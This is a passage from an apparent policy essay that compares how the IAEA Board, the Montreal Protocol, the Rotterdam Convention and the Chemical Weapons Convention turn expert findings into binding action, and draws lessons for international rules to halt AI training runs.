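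Individual safeguards agreements follow a standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), better known as INFCIRC/153. Its paragraph 19 lets the Board report a state if the agency cannot rule out diversion, meaning the use of nuclear material for weapons. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch a state building a bomb. Carlson (2022) explains in *IAEA safeguards* that the negotiators doubted the agency would ever be able to prove diversion. He thinks the Board still needs evidence that diversion is more likely than not, unless the state has refused to cooperate, which is enough for a finding by itself. By that standard, the panel in the hypothetical case, which estimated 30 percent, could not have secured a halt against a cooperative company.

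Before it acts, the Board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The state cannot take the Board's findings under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 to arbitration, although most other unresolved disputes about an agreement go to a tribunal.

### Who determines non-compliance

The Statute makes the inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", but the Board acts on non-compliance that the Board itself finds. After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, Iran used this ambiguity to argue that the decision had no legal basis, because the inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". On this view, the Board, a political body, may approve or reject an expert finding but cannot make its own.

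Goldschmidt (2009) replies in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the missing word is irrelevant. He headed the IAEA's safeguards department when inspectors reported on Iran, Libya and South Korea. In February 2004, the Director General wrote that Libya, which had admitted to a secret weapons program, was "in breach of its obligation to comply" with its agreement, and the Board treated this as non-compliance. The November 2003 report on Iran used the same phrase, so Goldschmidt sees no reason to read it differently.

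Goldschmidt has the stronger legal argument. Paragraph 19 leaves it to the Board to find that the agency cannot rule out diversion, and the Board needs only "relevant information" from the Director General to do so. In an older IAEA account of the procedure, the Board likewise satisfies itself that there is a case to answer. Findlay (2015) argues in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that the Board should take full responsibility for these judgments.

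In practice, the secretariat describes what a state failed to do, and the Board decides whether that counts as non-compliance. This spares the staff from formally accusing a government whose cooperation they need on their next visit, but it also makes an override almost invisible. A Board that disagreed with a formal finding of non-compliance would have to contradict the inspectors. If they have listed only "failures", the Board can express concern, thank the state for its help and go no further, without rejecting any finding.

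### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and within months the inspectors' samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had produced. In February 1993, the Director General asked to inspect two places that might hold waste showing how much North Korea had actually produced. This required a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine sites, and North Korea refused. On 25 February the Board called on North Korea to comply, and on 12 March the country announced that it would leave the NPT.

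The Board met again on 31 March and 1 April. Its decision rested on both non-compliance and the agency's inability to verify that there had been no diversion, as the title of the IAEA's *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* records. The second resolution came five weeks after the first, making this the fastest of the decisions in the table.

The IAEA's speed achieved little at the Security Council. In May 1993, the Council urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honor its agreement, but imposed no sanctions. China, which had voted against the finding in Vienna, abstained. The United States then negotiated with North Korea outside the procedure in the Statute, and in October 1994 secured a freeze on plutonium production, monitored by IAEA inspectors. The freeze lasted eight years, until North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002.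 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, the year the Council first imposed sanctions.

### Iran, 2003–06

On 10 November 2003, the Director General reported that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear activities, in breach of its safeguards agreement. Goldschmidt calls the report comprehensive and damning, but the Board made no finding that month.

The explanation is a deal made three weeks earlier. The foreign ministers of France, Germany and Britain had gone to Tehran, where Iran agreed to suspend uranium enrichment, the process that makes reactor fuel and, if taken further, material for bombs. Iran also agreed to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In return, the ministers declared that the Board should be able to resolve the situation if Iran fully implemented these measures. Goldschmidt writes that people understood this as a promise not to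 seek a referral to the Security Council if Iran kept its side of the deal.

The Europeans had given up a finding in exchange for something close to a halt. A referral might have led to an order to suspend enrichment after months of argument, whereas Iran had agreed to suspend it immediately. But the suspension lasted only as long as Iran wanted it to. In the summer of 2004, Iran notified the agency that it would resume some enrichment-related work, and in August 2005 it restarted a plant that converts uranium into feed material for enrichment.

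The Board found Iran in non-compliance the next month, more than twenty-two months after the report that described most of the breaches. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, resolving to "address the timing and content" of that report later. It reported Iran in February 2006, with Russia and China voting in favor. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month, according to the IAEA (2025). The Security Council demanded a suspension of enrichment in July 2006 and imposed its first sanctions on 23 December, three years and six weeks after the report on the breaches.

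### Syria, 2007–11

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. Inspectors reached the site the following June and found uranium particles whose origin they could not determine. By then, Goldschmidt writes, Syria had cleared, levelled and landscaped the ground, and it refused access to other locations. He argued that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria thirty days to provide access and requested a special inspection if it did not.

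The Board waited until June 2011, after the Director General concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and the Security Council took no action. The delay probably did less harm than in Iran's case, since the suspected reactor no longer existed. But Israel had stopped the project without waiting for a finding, and it did something similar in 2025.

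### Iran, 2025–26

The Board's next finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites in Iran. Five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 had demanded cooperation without success. On 12 June 2025, in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), the Board found that Iran was in non-compliance and that the agency could not rule out diversion. As in 2005, it put off deciding the "timing and content" of the report. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site.

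Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in. The vote did not necessarily cause the attack, which must have taken much longer than a day to prepare. But the Board had allowed for months of further diplomacy, and its finding did not protect Iran in the meantime. The strikes also disrupted inspections. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons, and Iran suspended cooperation.

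The Board put off the report in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026, each time to let Iran choose a different path, according to *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The Board did demand full compliance in its November resolution, and Iran then cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Another war began in February 2026. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026), the Board restated the finding and said only that it stood ready to act. Later that month, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, announced that a deal with Iran gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister denied this, according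 to The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

On 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The four sponsors told the other members that the inspectors had done their job and "it's time that the Board do the same". By then nobody outside Iran could confirm what had happened to its most dangerous material, uranium enriched to 60 percent. Before the strikes, the agency had estimated that stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

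Russia, China and Iran condemned the vote in a joint statement for politicizing "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's ambassador added that the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". The Security Council met on 27 October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any sanctions.

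Sanctions had already returned in 2025 through a procedure with the opposite default. The 2015 nuclear deal had suspended the Council's earlier resolutions on Iran. Under the Council resolution that endorsed the deal, a party could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but a Western permanent member could veto any resolution to prevent it. Britain, France and Germany complained in late August, and six resolutions were back in force by the end of September, as the British ambassador, Corinne Kitsell (2025), reminded the Board. Iran disputes the legality of the procedure. It restored sanctions within a month, though the Council probably could not have imposed any on Iran under its ordinary voting rule.

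### Undeclared experiments in South Korea

In 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic research institute had enriched uranium with lasers. Inspectors also investigated undeclared plutonium work. The Director General called the failure to report these activities a matter of serious concern. Yet in November 2004 the Board only endorsed its chairman's summary of the discussion. It adopted no resolution, made no finding of non-compliance and did not report the matter to the Security Council. The Board handled a similar list of failures by Egypt the same way the following year.

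Critics say the agency treats states unequally. *2015 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2016), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, accuses it of singling out Iran for discriminatory standards. Goldschmidt, who is no defender of Iran, considers South Korea's breaches clear non-compliance and thinks political considerations dominated the Board's decision. A referral would have been embarrassing because South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear program. It would also have looked odd because Iran's much worse violations had not yet led to a finding.

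The other explanation is that the Board made a reasonable judgment about matters that inspectors could not settle. Inspectors can detect an undeclared experiment from a uranium sample, but they can't tell from it whether a government wanted a bomb or had lost track of its own scientists. Carlson writes that a failure to declare material can come from misunderstanding, poor training or weak oversight, and that all three were evident in both South Korea and Egypt. South Korea had come forward itself, let inspectors interview people and visit sites, and used only small quantities. The secretariat later concluded that all of South Korea's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, which supports the Board's judgment.

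Libya also cooperated fully after confessing, but the Board declared it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council welcomed its cooperation, and no sanctions followed. The Board could have treated South Korea the same way, so cooperation can explain a mild response but not why the Board made no finding of non-compliance. Intent may still account for the difference, since Libya had been trying to build a weapon and nobody had shown that South Korea's government was. The small quantities in South Korea's case are a weaker explanation, because Iran had tested its centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas.

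Iran's own case fits neither explanation neatly. If the Board had been determined to single Iran out, it could have made a finding in November 2003. If it was judging Iran's past intentions, it's hard to see why it waited until September 2005, nearly two years after it learned of the main concealment. Between those dates, Iran became less willing to keep enrichment suspended. The Board seems to have used its finding to apply pressure, withholding it when a state was giving the other members what they wanted.

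The secretariat may have drawn the distinction before the Board did. Its reports on Iran and Libya described breaches of the "obligation to comply", while those on South Korea and Egypt described failures to report activities in accordance with their obligations. The inspectors may have seen a real difference in seriousness, or they may have known which governments the Board was willing to confront. The published reports don't show which explanation is right.

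### Goldschmidt's proposals for automatic consequences

Goldschmidt wants to remove some of this discretion. Any special report by the secretariat on a particular state would count as a report of non-compliance unless the secretariat explicitly stated otherwise. Inspectors would no longer need to use the term "non-compliance", so a government could not use its absence as an excuse. He would apply the new standard to South Korea and Egypt retrospectively, but report them to the Security Council for information only, as the Board had done with Libya.

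He also proposes that the Security Council adopt two general resolutions before the next case arises. The first would require any state found in non-compliance to suspend its most sensitive work, including enrichment, if it did not cooperate fully in correcting the problem. The second would apply to any state that left the NPT after such a finding, as North Korea tried to do. It would treat the withdrawal as a threat to international peace and require the state to surrender the nuclear equipment and materials it had received under safeguards.

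The permanent members would then vote on a general rule rather than on an ally or adversary, and none of them could veto its application to a particular state. But the proposals leave the Board's discretion largely intact. Goldschmidt accepts that even after a report of non-compliance, the Board need not make a formal finding if it thinks the circumstances don't warrant one. A majority of the Board could still spare a state by making no finding. The Council has not adopted either resolution, and any permanent member could have blocked them.

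Goldschmidt acknowledges the objection that if each special report amounted to an accusation, the secretariat might avoid issuing them and bury serious breaches in its annual report instead. He thinks the risk is very low, because a cover-up could ruin the agency's credibility if secret activities later came to light. That is a good argument against outright concealment, but it's less convincing against softer wording. His proposal would make softer wording easy, since officials could add a sentence stating that the report is not one of non-compliance.

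A more serious reply is that the Board's discretion kept inspectors in Iran and diplomacy open. The best evidence is the 2003 deal, which gave inspectors wider access to Iran for a little over two years. That access ended the same month the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT two weeks after the Board demanded a special inspection. A state that expects an automatic order to suspend enrichment also has less reason to admit a violation.

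But Libya's experience shows that a state can keep cooperating after a finding against it, and Goldschmidt's rule would require a suspension only from states that didn't cooperate. In 2025 and 2026, the Board waited and got very little in return. According to the four sponsors, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility in the final reporting period before the September vote. This is a poor test of whether waiting works in normal conditions, because Iran might have cooperated if it hadn't been bombed. Discretion seems to have been most useful when a state was offering something inspectors could check, as Iran did in 2003, and it is much harder to defend when it lets the Board wait indefinitely for a state that is offering nothing.

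### Silence as a decision, and the limits of the comparison with AI

The long delays came from governments that wanted the finding but chose to postpone the report, not from opponents who blocked a majority. Opponents never cast more than six votes in the decisions listed in the table, and in June 2025 the resolution's supporters outnumbered them nineteen to three. Because the default was no action, supporters could hold the report in reserve as a threat, which they would have lost by using it. The vote counts are subject to a selection effect, since sponsors rarely bring a resolution they expect to lose, and abstainers might have voted no on a harsher text. Even so, an AI law that requires ratification is likely to face delay from supporters of a halt as well as from opponents.

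Silence also left nobody clearly responsible, because no government had to vote against reporting Iran in the autumn of 2025 or vote that South Korea had complied. Under Goldschmidt's first proposal, officials would at least have to write down that a breach did not amount to non-compliance. An AI law could put the same duty on the political body and require it to hold a recorded vote on every finding by a fixed date.

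The IAEA's process would be too slow to stop a training run that lasts a few months. Its Board regularly meets only about once a quarter. In the North Korean case, the Board took five weeks to move from one resolution to the next, after months of inspections, and even five weeks would let a developer finish a large part of the run. Delay may also do more lasting harm in AI than in nuclear matters. Uranium particles still gave inspectors evidence of work that Iran had ended in the early 2000s, and a state can dilute enriched uranium or ship it abroad. But a company can copy a finished model in minutes, and nobody could be sure of having deleted every copy.

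AI evaluators would probably also be in a weaker position than nuclear inspectors. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors report how much material is missing, with limits of accuracy. AI evaluators would present exam scores and disputed transcripts, which a reluctant council could dismiss more easily than a report of a missing kilogram of plutonium.

In one respect, the IAEA's record makes ratification look better than it would be under a treaty on AI. The five states that can veto action in the Security Council are also the five that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, and they don't have to accept the full safeguards that apply to everyone else. So no permanent member has had to decide whether to shut down its own program because of an IAEA finding. Permanent members have shielded Iran and Syria, where they had much less at stake. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be voting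 on their own companies.

The best argument for discretion is much weaker within a single country, though. The IAEA has to consider whether a state will expel its inspectors, because it can't make a government let them back in. If a company locks out government evaluators, the government can fine it, seek a court order or send the police.

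## Voting on scientific assessments: the Montreal Protocol and the Rotterdam Convention

The IAEA's Board votes on whether a country has broken the rules. Under two treaties on chemicals, governments instead vote on substances that experts have assessed. Under both treaties, an assessment takes effect only if governments act on it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, have repeatedly turned assessments into binding limits, while the parties to the Rotterdam Convention, which covers trade in hazardous chemicals, have gone twenty years without adopting a recommendation on asbestos. The treaties' voting rules explain part of this difference, but probably not all of it.

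### From assessment to binding limit

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* limits how much of each listed substance a country may produce and consume. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess these limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs. The panels describe the state of the ozone layer, what is damaging it and which substitutes exist, and governments decide what to do about it. The panels don't issue a yes-or-no finding that would trigger a ban.

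Article 2(9) then lets the parties "adjust" the controls on a substance that the treaty already covers. The secretariat must send them the proposal at least six months before the meeting. They must try to reach consensus, but they can vote as a last resort. An adjustment passes with two-thirds of the votes cast, if these include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. It binds every party, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after the United Nations notifies the parties, unless the decision sets another date. Adjustments do not require national ratification, and an outvoted government can avoid one only by leaving the Protocol, which requires a year's notice.

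Suppose that 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote. The developing countries could reach the required two-thirds, 100 votes, by themselves, but they would still need 21 developed countries to agree. Any 20 developed countries could therefore block the adjustment, but one or two could not.

The original rule favored the biggest users of the controlled substances, because the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. A few rich countries accounted for most of that consumption. *The London Amendment* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, 1990) replaced this test with the double majority, which gave developing countries a collective veto. It also created a fund to pay their agreed extra costs. These countries could also delay their own cuts by ten years.

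Adding a new substance is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that do little harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. The United States did not ratify it until 2022. A government that joins the Protocol therefore accepts that others may tighten its existing limits against its will, but it can refuse limits on new substances.

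### Seven rounds of adjustments

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven rounds of adjustments, the last in 2018. The first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and halons, which put out fires. Later rounds also covered hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less harmful replacement for CFCs, and the pesticide methyl bromide.

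| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End of CFCs and halons in developed countries by 2000, instead of a 50 percent cut in CFCs |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | The same phase-outs by 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons |
| Vienna, 1995 | First end date for methyl bromide in developed countries (2010), and a lower cap on HCFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | End of methyl bromide in developed countries by 2005 |
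| Beijing, 1999 | Tighter limits on the CFCs that developed countries could still make for developing ones |
| Montreal, 2007 | End of most HCFC use in developing countries by 2030, ten years earlier than planned |
| Quito, 2018 | Small allowances for HCFCs in fire protection and a few other uses |

The parties seem to have adopted all seven adjustments by consensus, with no known vote on any of them. The voting rule may still have mattered, because a government that expects to lose a vote has good reason to trade its consent for a later deadline or an exemption, whereas a government with a veto can hold out. The original treaty also put the burden on opponents of the 50 percent cut in CFCs, which would apply unless two-thirds of the parties decided otherwise.

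The early adjustments were quick by treaty standards. Within about five years of signing, the parties had gone from a 50 percent cut in CFCs to a ban. But a proposal normally takes at least a year to become binding, because it requires six months' notice before the meeting and another six months after the parties are notified of the decision, so this procedure would also be too slow to stop a training run.

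### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting crops such as strawberries. When the parties agreed in 1997 to end its use in developed countries by 2005, they allowed exemptions for "critical uses". According to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, a use qualifies only if losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and no feasible alternative exists. Both tests involve economics as well as atmospheric science, which gave governments many grounds for dispute.

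American growers first applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where biologists and economists reviewed their requests. In February 2003, the US government asked the other parties for about 10,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for sixteen uses, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2006). Two expert bodies, the Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee and the panel above it, evaluated each country's request and made non-binding recommendations. In *Decision XVI/2* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), the parties specified that the experts review requests and the parties themselves assess whether a use is critical. The US government told the committee that it was "vitally important" to treat these requests differently from exemptions for other ozone-depleting substances.

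The parties deadlocked over the exemptions in November 2003. After two rounds of informal talks, they held an extraordinary meeting in March 2004 and granted the United States 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide for the first year of the ban. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from stocks. The United States could therefore obtain as much new methyl bromide as in the year before the ban. In 2003 and 2004, the treaty limited developed countries to 30 percent of their 1991 level, which for the United States was about 25,528 tonnes.

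The parties later added to the American exemption for 2005. The table gives the EPA's totals for each year as a share of the 1991 baseline, with the rough equivalent in tonnes.

| Year | US request (% of baseline) | Granted (% of baseline) | Granted (tonnes, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 9,400 |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 8,200 |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 6,600 |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 5,400 |
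| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 4,300 |
| 2010 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 3,200 |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 2,100 |
| 2012 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 560 |

The United States then received exemptions of roughly 440, 380 and 230 tonnes for 2014, 2015 and 2016. By 2016, the only remaining users were Californian strawberry growers and producers of dry-cured pork, according to the EPA's *Methyl Bromide*. The United States then stopped requesting exemptions. The parties were still approving them for other countries in 2024.

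Between 2005 and 2013, the parties granted the United States between 86 and 95 percent of the methyl bromide it requested each year. This came to about 41,000 tonnes, or 1.6 times the country's 1991 use, all after the date when use was supposed to end. An expert for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that the new production in the 2005 exemption alone would lead to more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer. Morrissey (2006) reported to Congress in *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that other parties and environmental groups opposed the exemptions.

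But the exemptions shrank every year, and the procedure probably helped. Each exemption covered a fixed amount for a fixed period, and growers who wanted more had to show again that they had no alternative. If the parties agreed on nothing, the ban applied, so a deadlock hurt the government asking for an exemption, whereas in the IAEA's procedure it helps the state under investigation. National regulators could also allow less than the parties had granted. The EPA authorized 4,813.5 tonnes for 2008, as reported in PCT's *EPA authorizes critical uses of methyl bromide for 2008*, when the parties had approved about 5,400.

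A halt on AI training could work similarly, with an automatic ban above some limit and temporary exemptions that politicians have to approve. Temporary exemptions would be a weaker control on AI, because a company that gets a single exemption can finish its model and keep it, whereas a farmer who loses one has no fumigant for the next season. Annual renewal wouldn't offer much protection unless it also covered the use of the finished model.

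### What American courts made of the parties' votes

NRDC thought the EPA had been too generous even under the 2004 decision. The parties had asked governments to account for existing stocks and take all feasible steps to minimize critical uses. The EPA allowed the maximum amount of new production without subtracting the full stockpile, which seems to have been at least as large as the entire exemption. It also let other users draw on the stocks. NRDC sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act required the agency to comply with the Protocol and therefore with the parties' decisions under it.

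The D.C. Circuit ruled against NRDC in August 2006, holding that the decisions were political commitments, enforceable through international negotiation but not in American courts. The Protocol left the details of the exemption to later agreement, and the judges treated this as an "agreement to agree", which courts usually don't enforce even in a contract. They gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to conserve fuel, and reasoned that nobody would think American law had changed if delegates later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour.

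The court also worried that if the parties' decisions were law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or the treaty could change without the Senate's consent. The judges avoided ruling on this constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, called the holding "precise and limited" and left open whether a court would have to follow the judgment of an international tribunal that the United States had agreed to obey. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) observed that commentators nevertheless seized on the constitutional passage.

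Adjustments carry more weight in US law than exemption decisions, because the Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include adjustments that the parties adopt. But for methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow a schedule no stricter than the one in force on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later voted for an earlier phase-out date, the United States would have had an international obligation to meet it, but the EPA could not have imposed it under that provision.

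The ruling matters for any halt that an international council adopts by vote. Suppose the United States ratifies an AI treaty, the council votes to stop an American company's training run, and the administration does nothing. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, an outside group could not force the government to stop the run merely because the treaty authorized the vote. Congress would first have to pass a law requiring an agency to carry out such decisions. The company might then challenge that law as an unconstitutional delegation, and it is unclear whether the challenge would succeed.

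Congress would probably be safest defining the trigger itself and requiring an American official to issue the order when the treaty's experts find that a model has reached it. That would leave less lawmaking to the foreign body. It would also give the official a chance to refuse, so the statute would need a deadline and a way to force a decision. A president who wanted to comply without new legislation would need an existing power, such as the one the Commerce Department had over exports in June 2026, and a successor could stop using it.

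Anyone suing to enforce a halt would also have to show a personal injury. The court let NRDC sue because the EPA estimated that its rule created a lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer of about one in 129,000, which implied a few cases among the group's nearly half a million members. Both sides relied on the same quantitative model. No comparable model exists for the danger from one training run, so a court might dismiss a similar group's suit before ruling on the treaty.

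### Chrysotile asbestos and the Rotterdam Convention

The Rotterdam Convention requires much less of its members than the Montreal Protocol, because listing a chemical in Annex III doesn't ban it. Importing countries receive information about its dangers and can decide whether to accept shipments, a procedure known as prior informed consent. Before a listing, at least two countries from different regions must have banned or severely restricted the chemical. The Chemical Review Committee, a panel of government-appointed experts, checks their evidence against the treaty's criteria and recommends whether to list it. The conference of the parties then has to approve the listing by consensus.

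Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the form of asbestos still in wide commercial use, mostly in building materials. The committee found that it met the criteria for listing, and the conference accepted that finding in 2006. But Canada, Russia, Ukraine, India and a few others refused to list it. The parties have reconsidered it repeatedly at later conferences, with the same result. After the listing failed again in 2017, Arthur Frank of Drexel University complained of "the tyranny of the minority", Chemistry World reported.

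The membership of that minority has changed considerably. Canada and Ukraine were still objecting in 2011, according to Insurance Journal (2011). By 2023, the opponents were Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan, as the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen wrote in *UN Convention Defiled*. Canada had closed its mines by then and no longer had an export trade to protect. Losing such a prominent opponent might have decided the matter under majority rule, but it made no difference under consensus, because one objection is enough to block a decision and several countries still objected.

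The latest conference met in Geneva in 2025. Six of the convention's 167 parties opposed listing chrysotile, and the parties put it on the agenda for the next meeting, according to the *Summary report* of the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which covers UN environmental talks. The parties listed two of the ten chemicals they considered, the pesticide carbosulfan and certain formulations of the pesticide fenthion. The next conference will be in Panama City, tentatively from 19 to 30 April 2027.

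According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, countries that used carbosulfan and fenthion had earlier blocked their listing, while countries that produce the remaining eight chemicals were behind almost all of the current blockages. This makes sense because a farmer can often switch to another pesticide, but a country that mines asbestos has nothing else to sell from the mine, and the convention has no fund to compensate it.

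Objectors say that a listing works like a ban in practice, because private certification schemes and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization treat listed pesticides as highly hazardous. Argentina complained that its farmers lose access to markets. Observers replied that major certifiers had already classed many of these chemicals as hazardous before any listing. The objectors' fears may be exaggerated, but an official finding can have commercial effects beyond its legal ones. A company could likewise lose customers and investors if experts found its AI model dangerous, even if politicians cancelled the halt.

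In 2025, opponents of listing several other chemicals also disputed that the criteria had been met. Brazil said that the committee kept relying on national regulations that "clearly lack in quality". That criticism may be fair in some cases. But because any state can block a listing whether or not its scientific objection is sound, nobody has to resolve the disagreement.

Chlorpyrifos, another pesticide, shows how much the decision procedure matters. On 4 May 2025, the parties to the Stockholm Convention, a separate treaty on long-lasting pollutants, agreed to eliminate it. That convention also aims for consensus but allows a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. Four days later, at the same joint meeting, Russia opposed adding chlorpyrifos to the Rotterdam list, even though listing would only have required countries to share information about it.

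Politics affects the Stockholm procedure mainly through exemptions. The parties have never overturned their expert committee's recommendations, but in 2025 they negotiated a long list of uses that could continue, including many the committee had not considered necessary. Some exemptions for a group of industrial chemicals last until 2041. A council that cannot easily reject a halt on AI training may face the same pressure to exempt particular companies or military projects.

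### Attempts to change the consensus rule

In 2016, twelve African countries proposed amending the Rotterdam Convention so that the parties could list a chemical by a vote when consensus failed. They withdrew the proposal in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*. To get around the blocking states, Switzerland, Australia and Mali then proposed a new annex for chemicals that the experts had recommended but the conference could not agree to list. According to *Proposal to amend the Rotterdam Convention* (2023), a brochure explaining the plan, the annex would take effect once three-quarters of the parties had ratified the change, but only for those that had. Those parties could then add chemicals to it by a three-quarters vote.

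The plan would not have forced much on the exporting countries, because they could have stayed out. An observer from the United States, which is not a party, still warned against departing from consensus (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). When Nigeria called for a vote in May 2023, Russia twice challenged the decision to hold one. The amendment received 92 of 132 votes, or 70 percent (*Be Aware of Toxic Chemicals in Everyday Life*, Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). It needed three-quarters, or 99. A two-thirds rule like the Montreal Protocol's would have required only 88 votes, though the Protocol also requires a majority in each group of countries.

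In 2025, Kazakhstan proposed dropping any item that the conference failed to settle after three ordinary meetings. Chrysotile had passed that point many years earlier, so the proposal would have made the temporary block on it permanent. Kazakhstan withdrew the idea. The general rules on voting remain in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and the parties have put them on the agenda for 2027. Once a treaty requires consensus, the states that benefit from that requirement can usually keep it in place, so the founders of an AI agreement would have to settle the voting rule before anyone knew whose training run would be stopped.

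### Which conditions AI training shares

The Montreal Protocol's voting rule does not fully explain its success. The parties apparently never used the vote, and several other conditions helped. Scientists could measure the loss of ozone and trace it to particular chemicals. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for CFCs, and some stood to profit from selling them. Where substitutes were poor, as with methyl bromide, governments demanded exemptions despite the same voting rule. Agreement on the science was not enough by itself, since the Rotterdam parties accepted the case against chrysotile and still couldn't list it.

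Governments have some agreed science on AI in the *International AI Safety Report*, which resembles the ozone panels' assessments, but they have no treaty under which to turn it into limits. Capability tests would also be a less reliable basis for limits than computing power. If states had already agreed to limit training compute, they could lower the limit as the ozone parties lowered the limits on CFCs. Lowering the threshold in the MIRI draft from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would be a similarly narrow change. Adding a new type of trigger, such as a model's ability to deceive its evaluators, would be closer to adding a new substance, and states would probably insist on ratifying it separately.

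Substitutes are a bigger problem. A hospital or bank can often use an existing model instead of a new one, so customers like these might tolerate a halt fairly well. But a company that wants to lead the market, or a government that wants a military advantage, wants a model better than its rivals', and an older model is no substitute. A halt that applied to every competitor at once would at least preserve their relative positions, which is a reason to prefer general limits over stopping one company at a time.

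The double majority would also work differently. Suppose a treaty required separate majorities of states with frontier developers and states without. If the first group were only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so either could still block a halt on its own companies. The rule would mainly stop the other states from outvoting these two, while giving those other states a collective veto. It could override one of the leading countries only if more states joined the first group.

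The ozone treaty had another advantage against states that refused to cooperate. Its parties banned trade in controlled substances with countries that had not accepted the limits, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. An AI treaty could restrict sales of advanced chips in a similar way. That would put pressure on a country that imports its chips, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of them.

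## Treaty findings and inspections that proceed unless states vote them down

Under the Rotterdam Convention, supporters of a listing have to win over every other party. Under a reverse vote, a proposal passes unless opponents assemble a majority against it, usually by a deadline. Two arms control treaties use opposite rules for nearly the same decision: whether to send inspectors into a country that another member suspects of cheating.

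### Two rules for sending inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The request goes to the Executive Council and to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who starts preparing as soon as the paperwork is in order. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The Council can stop the inspection if, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all 41 members vote to do so because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

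Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, three-quarters of the Council's 41 members, rounded up. Any eleven members can therefore keep it going by voting against stopping it, abstaining or being absent. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote but the threshold is still 31, so nine are enough to keep the inspection going.

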